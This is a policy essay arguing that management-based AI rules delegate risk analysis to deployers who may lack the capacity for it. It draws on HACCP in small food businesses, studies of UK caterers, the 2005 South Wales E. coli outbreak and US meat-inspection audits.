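# Delegating AI Risk Management to Deployers Who Lack the Capacity to Do It

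## What it means to hand risk management to the firm

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls for them and keep records, but lets the firm choose the controls. Governments use it for food hygiene, chemical plants, mines and railways, and early AI laws borrow from it. A chemical company with a safety department can usually do this work, but a business with six staff and no specialist may not be able to. Businesses of that size now use AI products built on other companies' models.

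### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a firm's activity they regulate: planning, acting or output. A technology-based rule regulates how the firm acts by specifying equipment or steps. For a kitchen, it might require a particular oven and cooking time. A performance-based rule regulates output by setting a result the firm must reach or avoid, and might cap the bacteria in a served portion. A management-based rule regulates planning, so it requires the kitchen's owner to work out how the food could make somebody ill and what to do about it.

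In their account, which of these a government should choose depends on what it can easily find out. Prescribing a technology works when firms resemble one another and their methods stay stable. Prescribing a result works when an inspector can measure the result. Food fits neither case well. Inspectors in American meat plants had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Firms also vary a great deal. When the US Food and Drug Administration wrote rules for fruit juice alone, it remarked that no two processors had the same ingredient source, technique or premises. Chemical safety is similar. The American workplace standard for hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to public wastewater works, and the accidents it aims to prevent are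 rare, so an inspector has little to measure.

This argument by elimination shows that the regulator cannot write a good technology-based or performance-based rule, but it does not show that the firm can write a good plan. Coglianese and Lazer reach that conclusion by explicitly assuming that a firm can generally work out more easily than government how to achieve the result society wants.

Management-based rules also differ in how much they demand. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out, on the theory that firms required to look for reductions will find savings they want anyway. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Food rules usually require firms to follow their plans as well. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed a stricter system.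 The government would require each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances, and an agency would approve them or send them back. The company's own compliance group would enforce the rules, government inspectors would audit that group, and the state would punish violations of the company's rules as violations of law.

### The seven principles in a café kitchen

The best-known management-based rule is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Article 5 of Regulation 852/2004, the European food-hygiene law, requires food businesses to base their procedures on its seven principles. *Food Safety Management Systems*, a guidance page from Pembrokeshire County Council in Wales, reproduces them. Suppose a café wants to put roast chicken on the menu.

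1. Identify the hazards. The owner lists what in the dish could harm a customer. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), the international code behind most national food rules, counts any biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could damage health. For raw chicken the obvious entries are the bacteria *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*.
2. Find the critical control points. The owner follows the chicken from delivery to fridge to chopping board to oven to plate, and asks at which step control is essential. Cooking qualifies, because no later step will kill the bacteria. Clean hands and separate boards matter too, but the code treats these as general good hygiene, the groundwork on which a HACCP plan rests.
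3. Set a critical limit, the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The café writes down, say, 75°C at the thickest part of the meat. The seven principles contain no temperatures. The owner has to find a figure and have a reason for it.
4. Monitor. The cook pushes a probe thermometer into the largest piece of every batch.
5. Decide the corrective action in advance. If the probe reads 68°C, the chicken goes back in the oven and the cook tests it again. If the oven has failed, the batch goes in the bin.
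6. Verify. Once a week the owner checks the probe in iced water, watches the cook take a reading and looks through the log.
7. Keep records, on a scale that suits the nature and size of the business. For a café this may be a diary with a column of temperatures.

Monitoring, making corrections and keeping the log take up most of the daily work, but most of the thinking happens in the first three steps, and the other four won't catch a mistake made there. The code distinguishes verification, which checks whether a control is operating as intended, from validation, which checks whether the control can deal with the hazard when properly applied. A café owner can verify that the chicken reached 75°C, but deciding whether 75°C is hot enough takes a microbiologist, so every café in the country relies on someone else for that.

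### The AI supply chain

AI usually reaches its users through a chain of firms. A developer trains a general-purpose model, at great expense, and supplies it to other firms. An integrator builds a product on the model, such as a note-taking program for doctors or a system that takes restaurant orders, and may modify the model to do so. A deployer, such as a clinic, an employer or a restaurant, uses the product in its own work. Sometimes one firm fills two of these roles. For example, a restaurant that writes its own instructions for a developer's model and puts the result on its website is both integrator and deployer.

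*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an example that shows why the chain from developer to deployer matters. A restaurant uses a system built on a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. Then somebody has the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a wrong answer can kill. The restaurant created this hazard by finding a new use for a tool it already had, while the developer changed nothing and perhaps the integrator didn't either.

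The hazards of chicken, by contrast, are old, well documented and much the same from one kitchen to the next, so a café can take a cooking temperature from a leaflet. A general-purpose model acquires new hazards with new uses, and the model itself can change while the deployer is using it. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, points out that the models behind ChatGPT already differed markedly from their predecessors and that their makers would keep modifying them.

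### Four parts of capacity

To carry out the seven steps, the café needs expertise, information, control over the hazard, and time and money. These make up its capacity, and having plenty of one does not compensate for lacking another.

Without the expertise, the owner judges chicken by its colour, or sets the limit at 55°C because that feels hot to the touch. The cook then monitors, corrects and records against the wrong limit, so the log shows no problems.

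Information means knowledge of the specific chicken product the owner is serving. Suppose the supplier switches to a breaded fillet that is brown on the outside but raw in the middle, and is not clearly labeled as raw. Even an owner with every food-safety certificate will assume it is already cooked, only warm it through, and serve it raw.

An owner may also understand a hazard without being able to control it. Suppose the chicken arrives with a drug residue that survives cooking. The owner may know all about the residue, but no step in the kitchen removes it, so the premises have no critical control point for that hazard. The owner can only stop buying that chicken, which helps if another supplier sells chicken without the residue but not otherwise.

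Firms most often fail to manage risk because they lack time and money. The plan requires the cook to check the temperature of every batch. But at half past twelve, with a full room and no other cook, the cook skips the checks and fills in the temperatures at closing time.

A business can buy expertise, or borrow it. It can, at a price, find the time. Information and control are different because they often lie with another firm, and no amount of training at the café will supply them. The distinction carries over to AI with some force. Consider the restaurant with the allergy chatbot:

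- Expertise includes knowing that a fluent answer may be false. Coglianese and Crum observe that an accomplished lawyer should notice when a language model has invented a court case, while a prisoner conducting his own defence probably will not.
- Information includes what data the developer trained the model on and which tests it failed. The restaurant sees only the answers.
- Control, for most deployers, comes down to rewording the instructions, restricting the use or switching the product off. Retraining a model can take months and a large sum, and only a firm with access to the model's insides can do it.
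- Time and money go on testing, and on testing again whenever the developer changes the model.

Good answers are weak evidence that a model is sound. In another of their examples, a system that reads chest X-rays might learn to sort the images by the timestamp in the corner instead of by anything in the patient's chest. A radiologist who looks only at its answers could be satisfied with it for a long time.

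### The case for delegation

*Leashes, not guardrails* makes the best argument for giving the duty to the firm, despite the many ways it can fail. A guardrail is a fixed barrier beside a road, while a leash allows a dog some freedom as long as the walker keeps hold. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. Models differ in design and training, their uses range from cancer screening to film recommendations, and the harms differ with the uses. One research database lists more than a thousand risks. A regulator writing detailed rules for all of this would need to foresee uses that surprise even the developers.

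Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they address. A ban on using race as a variable may not stop discrimination, because a model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes, and the ban may hinder a developer who is trying to find and remove the bias. Performance standards work better for a tool with one narrow job. An AI-assisted brake, for example, can take the same test as any other brake, but nobody can list the outcomes to test for a model with open-ended uses. Liability doesn't require such a list, but it applies only after somebody is hurt, and the injured person may struggle to prove which firm in the chain was at fault.

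A management-based rule avoids these difficulties by requiring each firm to examine its own case. Coglianese and Crum envision a plan that would document what the AI system is currently used for, describe its goals and identify the ways it could fail or do harm. The firm would then repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and might have to red-team its system, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the paperwork. Narrow fixed rules could supplement this approach. For example, the law might require a chatbot to direct a person who asks for help with self-harm to a crisis line.

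The argument is especially strong for deployers. When the restaurant starts using its ordering system to answer allergy questions, it knows about the change, but the developer and the regulator very likely do not. A doctor who uses a note-taking program is better placed than its developer to judge what the program will be used for and how well it performs. Deployers are therefore a reasonable choice for noticing when a use has become dangerous, and any scheme that relieved them of every duty would need another way to obtain what they know.

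### What the case assumes about firms

The case for delegation rests on the claim that the firm knows more than the regulator. This is nearly always true of the setting, but it may not be true of the hazard. A café owner knows the kitchen better than any ministry does, but less about *Salmonella* than the ministry's microbiologists. The duty requires the firm to know enough about both the setting and the hazard to produce a plan that works, and a deployer can know more than the regulator about its setting and still fall well short of that.

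The formal model in Coglianese and Lazer shows which kind of failure the theory has in view. A firm pays a cost Cp to make a plan. Planning reveals M, the firm's net payoff from carrying the plan out, which may be negative; beforehand the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). The expected penalty is P1 for not planning, and P2 for planning and then not carrying the plan out. With no penalties, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than Cp and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. A firm that sees a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving has an E(M) of $100,000, and will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning turns up a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million:

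E(M) = (0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

When both planning and carrying out the plan go against the firm's interest, government has to make P1 and P2 large enough to change the firm's decision at each stage. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation, and they give food safety as an example.

This analysis mostly concerns what the firm wants. The firm's ability enters only through Cp and the unstated assumption that planning reveals M, so that a firm that has paid for a plan understands its options. That assumption fails when the firm lacks expertise or information. The owner can spend a week on the plan and know no more about the hazard than before. Raising P1 then has a perverse effect, because the cheapest way to escape the penalty is to obtain a document. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may go through the motions, and Coglianese and Crum repeat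 the warning for AI and call for audits, but in both works the remedy is aimed at a firm that could do better and doesn't want to. An auditor can find that the café's plan is poor, but that doesn't give the café any of the four things it lacked.

The theorists mostly describe large firms. Coglianese and Crum write of procedures that a company's "data scientists and engineers" would follow, and their cases of harm involve a self-driving car being tested, social media platforms, and software from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They extend the duty to firms that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, but a clinic or a restaurant has no data scientists to follow such procedures. In the handbook chapter, Coglianese and Crum say that firms are better placed than regulators to understand the problems with "the tools they develop". This is persuasive for developers, but it doesn't address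 businesses that bought their tools from somebody else. They add the condition that firms have the right incentives, but not that firms are able to manage the risks.

Braithwaite based his confidence in company rule-writing on studies of fifty large companies, some with compliance inspectors better trained than the government's. He accepted that firms too small to afford a compliance group would still need direct government monitoring. Food authorities came to a similar view, and the United Nations' food and health agencies wrote separate guidance for governments on the obstacles that HACCP presents to small businesses (FAO/WHO, 2006). Codex Alimentarius now states that not every food business has the expertise to conduct a hazard analysis, and it lets those without it rely on guidance from public authorities, universities or trade associations. The business must still check that the guidance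 fits its operations and covers all the relevant hazards, which takes some of the same expertise.

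## How small food businesses carry out a hazard-analysis duty

A café owner who takes a cooking temperature from a leaflet still has to learn that the law requires a hazard analysis, work out what that means for their kitchen, get staff to follow the controls, and review them when the menu changes. Caterers in England and Wales have had such a duty since at least 1995, when regulations required food business owners to identify the steps critical to food safety and to adopt, maintain and review adequate procedures for them. Owners did not have to put anything in writing, although a business with a written analysis could use it in court to show that it had taken proper care.

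*Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006) gives the fullest account of how caterers responded to this duty. The Food Standards Agency, the UK regulator responsible for food safety policy, funded the research.

### The 81 caterers

Small firms are hard to study because so few respond. One earlier survey approached 875 and received 15 replies. Yapp and Fairman used case studies instead. For each firm, they read the local council's file on its past compliance, taped an interview with the owner, and then assessed the premises themselves to compare the owner's account with what was in the kitchen. To sort the results, they adapted a model of compliance based on large food manufacturers. In that model, a firm identifies a rule, interprets it, decides whether it must change anything, chooses a response, tells the staff, carries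 it out and keeps checking.

The article never gives the number of firms, but it works out to 81, because a bar chart shows 80 firms lacking motivation and, according to the text, all but one did. The chart and the text otherwise agree only partly. A firm could count under several barriers.

| Barrier | Share in the text | Firms in the chart, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of motivation | all but one firm | 80 (99%) |
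| Lack of trust in the rules or inspectors | 83% | 66 (81%) |
| No effective management system | 84% | 61 (75%) |
| Lack of knowledge | 62% | 50 (62%) |
| Lack of time | 54% | 44 (54%) |
| Unaware of problems on the premises | one-third | 32 (40%) |
| External factors, such as finding builders | one-fifth | 21 (26%) |
| Lack of money | about 20% | 16 (20%) |

The mismatches are too small to change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage. The firms were also not a random sample, because councils and other intermediaries helped the researchers reach owners willing to take part. Even in a random sample of 81 firms, a figure such as 42% would be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

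### Learning of the duty and interpreting it

A quarter of the caterers had never heard of hazard analysis. In a large company, somebody has the job of watching for new rules, but most of these owners did not see finding and reading regulations as part of running a business. More than two-thirds had what Yapp and Fairman call a reactive attitude, waiting for somebody else, usually the inspector (an environmental health officer from the local council), to tell them that a rule existed and what it meant for them.

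Owners also bring knowledge from earlier jobs. In a Food Safety Authority of Ireland survey of small food businesses, 70% of firms first inspected in 2007 or later knew about inspections from previous experience in the trade. Another 15% found out when the inspector visited. Owners who learned the trade in someone else's kitchen presumably also learned that kitchen's habits, good or bad.

About 42% of the English and Welsh owners did not know what hazard analysis meant, what it required of them, how to put it into practice or how to check the result. If that figure includes the quarter who had never heard of the term, about 17% of owners had heard of it but knew little more.

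Some owners also did not realise that they handled high-risk food, so they decided that temperature controls and hazard analysis were irrelevant to them. A duty to look for hazards is especially prone to this mistake because the owner needs some knowledge of the hazard to see that the duty applies. The same owners often misunderstood fixed rules too, but an inspector can point to a missing washbasin and the owner can see what is wrong.

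### Analysing the hazards

Experience in the trade sometimes made matters worse. More experienced caterers were more reluctant to use ordinary thermometers and less likely to attend hygiene courses, which they regarded as common sense. One publican preferred "the finger test" for temperature. Another doubted that a course could add anything to school science lessons from more than thirty years before. A cook can feel whether soup is hot, but the legal limit for most chilled food was 8°C, and nobody can reliably tell 8°C from 11°C by touch.

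About a third of the owners had not noticed food-safety problems on their premises until an inspector raised them, partly out of ignorance and partly because they were used to the conditions. One publican compared the dirt on the pub's walls to the mess that builds up unnoticed at home.

Walker, Pritchard and Forsythe (2003), in *Hazard analysis critical control point and prerequisite programme implementation*, looked more closely at equipment and records in 102 small and medium-sized food businesses in the UK. They followed the food from the purchase of ingredients to the customer, and filled in the questionnaire on the premises so they could check managers' claims. Only 40% of the businesses had a temperature probe. The other 60% could not have carried out the monitoring step in the roast-chicken plan, however well the plan was written. Of all 102 businesses, 60% kept commercial stock in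 domestic refrigerators. A commercial refrigerator is a serious expense for a small café, but a probe is cheap, so lack of money probably does not explain most of the missing probes.

About 65% of the businesses kept records of any kind, mainly temperature logs and delivery notes. Some had kept them for up to ten years, for no reason that the researchers could discover. Those owners had apparently learned that records matter without learning what they were for. Walker and colleagues expected small businesses to struggle with the full seven-step system if they sell many products and lack both in-house knowledge and access to experts. The number of products matters because a factory can spend months analysing one pie, while a café with forty dishes has to consider forty sets of steps, some of which change every week.

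### Writing the plan, running it and reviewing it

According to Yapp and Fairman's figures, 25 of every 100 caterers had never heard of hazard analysis. One-third of the other 75 had written documentation, and half of those 25 firms had reviewed it at least once. About 12 of every 100 caterers had therefore both documented their hazard analysis and reviewed it, which is roughly ten businesses in the sample.

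The 50 firms in the middle had heard of hazard analysis but had no written plan. They were not necessarily breaking the law, which did not yet require one. Owners who understood hazard analysis had often carried it out but felt they had no time to document it, while those who did not understand it had never started. An extra free afternoon would probably have produced a plan in the first kind of firm but very little in the second.

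Taylor (2001), in *HACCP in small companies*, lists similar obstacles, including a lack of suitable training, technical expertise, time and money, and singles out documentation, validation and verification as burdens. *EU food safety threat to farm firms* (FWi, 2001) describes a pilot project at Salford University, where Taylor worked, to guide small businesses through HACCP. Thirty firms were willing enough to apply, but only three completed it. A later government-funded project had better results. *Reducing the burden of hazard analysis critical control point (HACCP)* reports that small firms at first saw the system as complex, slow and nearly useless to them, but a number finished the work once they had guidance and support.

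Running a plan day after day takes management, and only 16% of the caterers had effective management systems, such as a general manager who dealt with food safety, regular staff meetings or a maintenance schedule. These were mostly businesses with more than 50 staff, whereas about 88% of businesses across the British hotel and restaurant trade employed fewer than ten people.

Without such systems, staff took temperatures incorrectly and nobody noticed until the next official inspection. Council files showed many faults that a competent and committed manager would have found before the inspectors did. The owners tended to blame the staff.

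### Compliance as doing what the inspector asked

Academics and enforcement agencies think of compliance as a continuous process in which the firm checks its own operation against the law and corrects any problems it finds. The caterers thought of it as finishing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit. Fairman and Yapp reached the same conclusion in a 2005 article, *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses*. Hutter and Amodu (2008), in *Risk Regulation and Compliance*, summarise that work as showing that, for small firms, compliance meant "doing all they were told to" at an inspection or advisory visit and had little to do with adhering to the law itself.

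On this understanding, a fridge complies if the inspector did not mention it, and the firm has nothing to do between visits. One publican described the aim as correcting any problems so that the inspectors would stay away for another 12 or 18 months. Owners also noticed when nobody followed up. An inspector told one baker to fit flyscreens over the windows. The baker had not done so by the next inspection, but the inspector at that visit never raised it, and the baker reasonably concluded that inspectors forget.

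The firms that had a written plan had likewise got help from a council officer or paid a consultant. Officers offered advisory visits, seminars and guidance for individual businesses, often giving the guidance as a checklist of points to put in the plan. This worked to some extent. Yapp and Fairman found that small firms were adopting hazard analysis most successfully where councils used prescriptive checklists.

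The law required owners to decide which steps were critical. Those who could not do so copied out the officer's checklist and from then on regarded the plan as the officer's responsibility. A duty meant to make firms analyse their own hazards had become an instruction again, now written by a council officer instead of Parliament. Such an owner has little reason to review the plan when adding a new dish, which may be part of why half the plans had never been reviewed.

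In Braithwaite's system of enforced self-regulation, firms write their own rules under government supervision. Supporters expect a business to be more committed to rules it has devised itself. The checklist firms had not devised theirs, so we can't use them to test that expectation. They do show that having a written plan is poor evidence that a firm wrote it.

Hutter and Jones (2006), in *Business Risk Management Practices*, found a further difficulty in relying on the inspector when they surveyed 204 people in 31 food retail and catering businesses in south-east England and Scotland. Managers ranked inspectors as the strongest outside influence on how they handled food risks, slightly ahead of consumers and far ahead of insurers or lawyers. Two-thirds of the businesses sought inspectors' advice, but only one of the 15 respondents from caterers with fewer than ten staff did. No business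 in the survey reported a bad relationship with its inspector, so hostility doesn't explain the difference. Hutter and Jones suggest that the smallest firms may lack the confidence to ask. Those firms therefore get their advice when an inspector happens to visit.

Hutter and Amodu, who wrote for the public inquiry into the 2005 *E. coli* outbreak in South Wales, say that enforced self-regulation depends on what they call the regulatory capacity of the business, and suits large companies with plenty of information and money. Small food businesses usually prefer detailed rules. They are less likely to hire consultants or belong to a trade association, so most of what they learn comes from the state, especially from inspections.

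The Hampton review, a 2005 British government inquiry into the burden of inspection on business, called for fewer inspections and more advice. But small caterers get most of their advice during inspections, so fewer inspections would tend to mean less advice. Risk-based inspection makes this worse because it typically rates small businesses as lower risk than large ones, so inspectors visit them less often.

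### Unwilling or unable

Regulators need to know why a firm fails to comply, since a fine may deter an owner who is cutting corners but do nothing for one who doesn't know how to comply. Yapp and Fairman used an older classification of firms that break rules. Amoral calculators break them because it is profitable. Political citizens usually obey the law but refuse to follow a rule they consider unreasonable. Organisationally incompetent firms break rules because they are poorly managed and lack knowledge.

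Yapp and Fairman found few amoral calculators, if any. At first many caterers looked like political citizens. The 83% counted as lacking trust had all consciously decided not to comply because of it. Nearly two-thirds of the owners disputed something an inspector had required because they thought it had nothing to do with food hygiene. One publican with a cracked floor said that nobody prepared food on it. Others thought that inspectors had to find some fault to justify their jobs.

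On closer examination, Yapp and Fairman found that many of these objections rested on a weak grasp of food safety, and they moved most of the firms into the incompetent group. That seems right for the owner who thinks chilled food needs no thermometer, but less obviously so for the publican with the tiles, who may have had a sound view of which hazards mattered. An owner who receives equally official orders about floor tiles and cooling rice could easily come to doubt both.

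The owners' motives also suggest that they were unable to comply more than unwilling. Three-quarters felt a legal duty to comply, often whether or not they agreed with the rule. Two-thirds wanted to protect the business from bad publicity, legal action or unhappy customers. Only 9% felt a moral duty. Owners with these motives should respond to a threat of punishment, but many did not know that they were breaking the law, and when the council prosecuted another business they did not connect the case with their own. Yapp and Fairman therefore doubted that starting with formal action would improve compliance.

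The remaining category, lack of motivation, applied to 80 of the 81 firms, so it cannot explain the differences between them. It is also hard to reconcile with the three-quarters who said the law moved them to act.

Yapp and Fairman argue that lack of time and money is mostly an excuse for giving food safety a low priority. Their argument is convincing about money, because much of food safety consists of hygienic practice, which costs little, and owners who blamed a shortage of builders had not looked very hard for one. It is less convincing about time, because a sole owner who also cooks and does the accounts has to take an hour for hazard analysis away from other work the business needs, and may have ranked the two sensibly given what they knew.

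The owner's knowledge seems to have mattered. Firms that had attended hazard-analysis seminars or received advisory visits had put more of the requirements into practice. Some of that difference may be because keener owners were more likely to attend.

### Evidence from other trades and later years

Yapp and Fairman studied one trade in England and Wales, before European law began requiring documented procedures based on HACCP in 2006. A repeat of the study would find more than 25 written plans per 100 firms today, if only because caterers can now fill in a ready-made pack such as Safer Food, Better Business. But the findings about knowledge and dependence on inspectors might still hold.

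The results are much better in manufacturing. Researchers for safefood, the public body that promotes food safety on the island of Ireland, spent two days on site at each company they evaluated. A HACCP team had devised the plan in 93% of the companies, and the staff who monitored critical control points understood their role in 95%. The researchers found no real difference between large companies and small to medium ones. But "small to medium" meant fewer than 250 people, and a firm that can assemble a HACCP team is a different sort of business from a café. The result suggests that headcount matters less than whether food safety is part of someone's job.

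Recent British surveys contradict the finding on distrust. In the Food Standards Agency's *Small and Micro FBO Tracking Survey Wave 4*, a telephone survey of 556 food businesses with fewer than 50 staff in autumn 2023, 90% agreed that food-safety rules were enforced fairly and constructively. In the agency's *Small and Micro Food Business Operator (FBO) Tracking Survey Wave 5*, with 700 interviews in autumn 2025, 96% called the rules effective at protecting the public and 88% called them reasonable and practical.

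Attitudes may well have improved in twenty years, but the methods also differ. Only 7% of the businesses approached in 2025 took part, and 436 of the 700 held the top hygiene rating. An owner can also tell a telephone interviewer that the rules protect the public and still ignore an order about floor tiles, the kind of decision Yapp and Fairman were asking about. The 83% figure should probably not be used to describe British caterers now.

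The 2025 survey is weaker evidence of what owners know. Some 88% of respondents felt well informed about the regulations that affected them, but interviewers did not test their understanding or inspect their kitchens. When asked where they got information about food safety, 34% named the Agency's website and about a quarter named the council. This suggests a real change, since owners now have a common source that does not depend on a visit.

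American evidence supports the finding that small food businesses depend on inspectors. In *From Corporate to Corner Store*, Rigdon, Flowers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 747 retail food businesses with 50 or fewer full-time employees across 28 states. Inspections were the most common way to confirm that food was safe, named by 81.5%. When writing their procedures, 61.4% used inspectors' input, and 84.9% looked to the health department for ideas on improvement. Outside auditors were involved at 9.4% of the small businesses, compared with 88.3% of the large brands in an earlier survey. About a third had a HACCP plan, although the law doesn't require most American restaurants to write one. Monitoring cold storage temperatures was the most common control, practiced by 93.5%, but only 73.2% monitored cooking temperatures and 38.3% kept temperature logs.

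The businesses were reporting on themselves, probably favorably. Regulators also distributed the survey through emails, newsletters and local agencies, so it was most likely to reach owners who already paid attention to them. That would inflate the figures for reliance on inspectors, though hardly enough to explain all of the reported reliance.

The American results on ownership of the plan are more encouraging than the British case studies. Owners had contributed to the procedures in 77.9% of the businesses and managers in 69.5%, so the inspector was usually one of several contributors. When asked how inspections should change, 10% wanted more teaching and more attention to serious risks than to floors, walls and ceilings, much as the publican with the cracked tiles had. Inspectors should come more often according to 5.3%, and less often according to 0.4%.

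## When the plan exists on paper only: inspection and verification

A caterer who copies out an officer's checklist has a document to show at the next inspection, and the inspecting officer has to decide whether it is any good. Under older food rules, officers mainly looked at the premises. They could see whether a kitchen had a washbasin and measure its fridge's temperature. Their job is harder under a hazard-analysis duty, because they must also judge whether the plan leaves out a hazard, whether the chosen temperature will kill the bacteria, and whether the cook took the readings in the log at the times recorded.

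An officer needs to know microbiology and the trade to judge the hazards and temperatures in a plan, and needs time on the premises to find out whether anybody follows it. Hutter and Amodu doubted that British inspectors were well placed to do this. Environmental health officers also dealt with housing, pollution, noise and workplace safety. Some larger councils had specialist food teams, but other councils were under pressure to use generalists. Hutter and Amodu saw some evidence that councils and the Meat Hygiene Service, the national inspectorate for abattoirs, were ill equipped for HACCP.

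### The South Wales outbreak

On 16 September 2005, a hospital doctor in Merthyr Tydfil reported that five children had arrived with bloody diarrhoea in two days. The cause was *E. coli* O157, a bacterium that lives harmlessly in cattle but can destroy human kidneys. *E. coli O157 outbreaks in the United Kingdom* (Pennington, 2014) describes how investigators traced the outbreak to cooked, sliced meat from John Tudor and Son, a Bridgend butcher that supplied school meals in four council areas. They found closely matching strains in patients, in leftover meat at five schools and in a raw joint at the butcher's. Thirty-one people went into hospital. Mason Jones, a five-year-old who had just started school, died on 4 October.

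The best figure to use for the outbreak is 157 cases across 44 schools, because it comes from Pennington, who chaired the public inquiry. Laboratories confirmed 118 of them, and the other 39 people were probable cases because they developed bloody diarrhoea during the outbreak. *Officer defends butcher decision*, a news report on the inquiry's hearings, wrongly lists the total of 157 as the number of probable cases, in addition to 118 confirmed ones. 4NI's *Butcher Blamed For Fatal E.Coli Breakout* (2009) gives 156, which probably leaves out the boy who died, and barfblog's *E. coli report* gives 161.

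The butcher, William Tudor, used one vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat. Bacteria from raw meat can stay on such a machine and contaminate cooked meat packed afterwards. Schools served the meat cold, so no later step would have killed the bacteria. Staff also weighed raw and cooked meat on the same scales and usually cleaned the machinery with a product for washing trucks.

Tudor had a HACCP plan. For some products it gave a cooling rate that, according to Pennington, was physically impossible. The plan left out the processing of cooked meat bought from other firms, which was a major part of the business. Most staff had never seen the plan or did not know what HACCP meant.

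The temperature records were false. A forensic scientist showed that somebody had written them in batches, and the longest run in one hand and one ink covered 28 July 2004 to 2 February 2005. Inspectors had visited on both dates. They came back in February because Tudor had failed to produce the records in January, saying they had been "taken home for updating". Somebody then seems to have written up six months of readings before that visit.

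### Dishonesty, incapacity and the inspectors' failures

Tudor lied to inspectors and often told staff to cut the bad parts off spoiled meat or hide it in faggots, a kind of meatball. In 2007 he pleaded guilty to seven food-safety offences, and the court sent him to prison for 12 months. More training would not have prevented any of this. Dishonest owners can also exploit a delegated duty more easily, because the firm supplies much of the inspector's evidence. An officer who checks the fridge with a thermometer does not need to trust the owner's temperature log.

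The firm's incapacity is harder to separate from its bad intent, since Pennington describes Tudor as ill-intentioned but well informed. But Tudor had nothing to gain from an impossible cooling rate, and someone who understood cooling would have invented a plausible one. The truck cleaner and the untrained staff could reflect either ignorance or indifference.

An earlier outbreak is a clearer case of incapacity. In 1996, meat from John Barr's butcher's shop in Wishaw, Scotland, caused 503 cases of the same infection, and 17 people died directly from it. The sheriff (a Scottish judge) who investigated the deaths concluded that Barr wanted to keep his shop clean but did not know how to make it safe. Staff wiped surfaces with a biodegradable washing-up liquid because senior staff thought "biodegradable" meant it killed bacteria. Pennington's laboratory found that *E. coli* could grow in the liquid.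 Environmental health officers had missed the hazards there too, so inspectors cannot rely on an owner's good intentions any more than on a full set of records.

Some of the failures in Bridgend came from a lack of expertise. Brian Curtis, a retired Food Standards Agency official, told the inquiry that Tudor's plan was neither valid nor safe and that the council's officers had not recognised its weaknesses (barfblog, *E. coli butcher played Russian Roulette with school meals*). According to barfblog's *E.coli butcher*, the officer responsible for advising on the plan had worked for the council for only a few months and had no experience with a business of that size.

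Other mistakes had little to do with science. One officer accepted the manager's account of training and cleaning at "face value", according to barfblog's *E. coli butcher failed to follow food safety rules*. Another did not check Tudor's claim that staff held hygiene certificates. In April 2001, an officer wrote in a file note that many of the temperature records were in the same handwriting and pen colour, and wondered whether somebody had made them up. None of the officers who took over the file followed this up. Six weeks before the outbreak, Tudor received a butcher's licence, which Pennington says he should not have had.

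Inspectors had recognised the danger years earlier at the abattoir that supplied Tudor. In August 1994 the abattoir scored 11 out of 100 for hygiene, the lowest score recorded in Great Britain. Advisers told the government to revoke its licence, but the abattoir stayed open, and in 2005 it still had not implemented the required HACCP system. Better-trained inspectors would not have helped much there unless somebody had acted on their findings.

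### Federal inspectors in American meat plants

American evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond Bridgend council. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Food Safety and Inspection Service oversaw HACCP in about 5,000 plants. The service inspected plants daily, so its staff had far more time in each one than a council officer has in a butcher's shop.

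When the service reviewed its inspectors' work in three districts, it found that in 51 of 56 sampled plants (about 91%) they had still failed to record basic defects in the plan, such as a hazard analysis without supporting documents. The sample was small, so the exact percentage matters less than how basic the defects were. The service did not expect inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because it knew they lacked the expertise.

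Specialist teams did judge the science at 47 plants that the service already considered risky, and found significant violations in the plans of 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of those 44. Fifteen of the 47 plants had not listed the pathogen that prompted the review as a likely hazard. One slaughter plant had identified a biological hazard in arriving animals and named government inspection as its control, even though the inspectors were supposed to check that the plant itself managed the hazard.

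The service chose these plants because they were in trouble, so the failure rate of 44 out of 47 does not represent plants nationally. But the teams' findings cast doubt on the ordinary inspection records. Inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations for a year at 55% of all plants, which surprised the service's officials. They had also recorded none in the previous 12 months at 10 of the 43 plants where the specialists found serious problems in carrying out the plan. A clean record could therefore mean that the plant was well run or that the inspector did not know what to look for.

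The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the service, accepted GAO's recommendations but thought GAO had given too little credit for the service's recent progress. The service had begun to appoint consumer safety officers with training in microbiology, statistics and plan design. In one district they reviewed 59 plants, most of which had shown signs of trouble. They suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told another 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days.

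### How a plan becomes paper compliance

A firm can comply only on paper without anybody lying. Suppose a café pays a consultant for a HACCP plan, and the consultant adapts one written for another kitchen. The new plan covers all seven HACCP principles and cites a source for every temperature, so it looks better than anything the owner could have written. But it describes cooling rice in a blast chiller, while the café's cook leaves the pan on the counter. The owner doesn't understand the plan well enough to notice. When the café starts selling vacuum-packed meals, nobody adds them to the plan. An inspector who compares the document with the seven principles will find nothing missing.

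Plans copied from a trade association or from the council's own checklist can fail in the same way. The inspector may find the council's checklist especially hard to criticise because a colleague supplied it.

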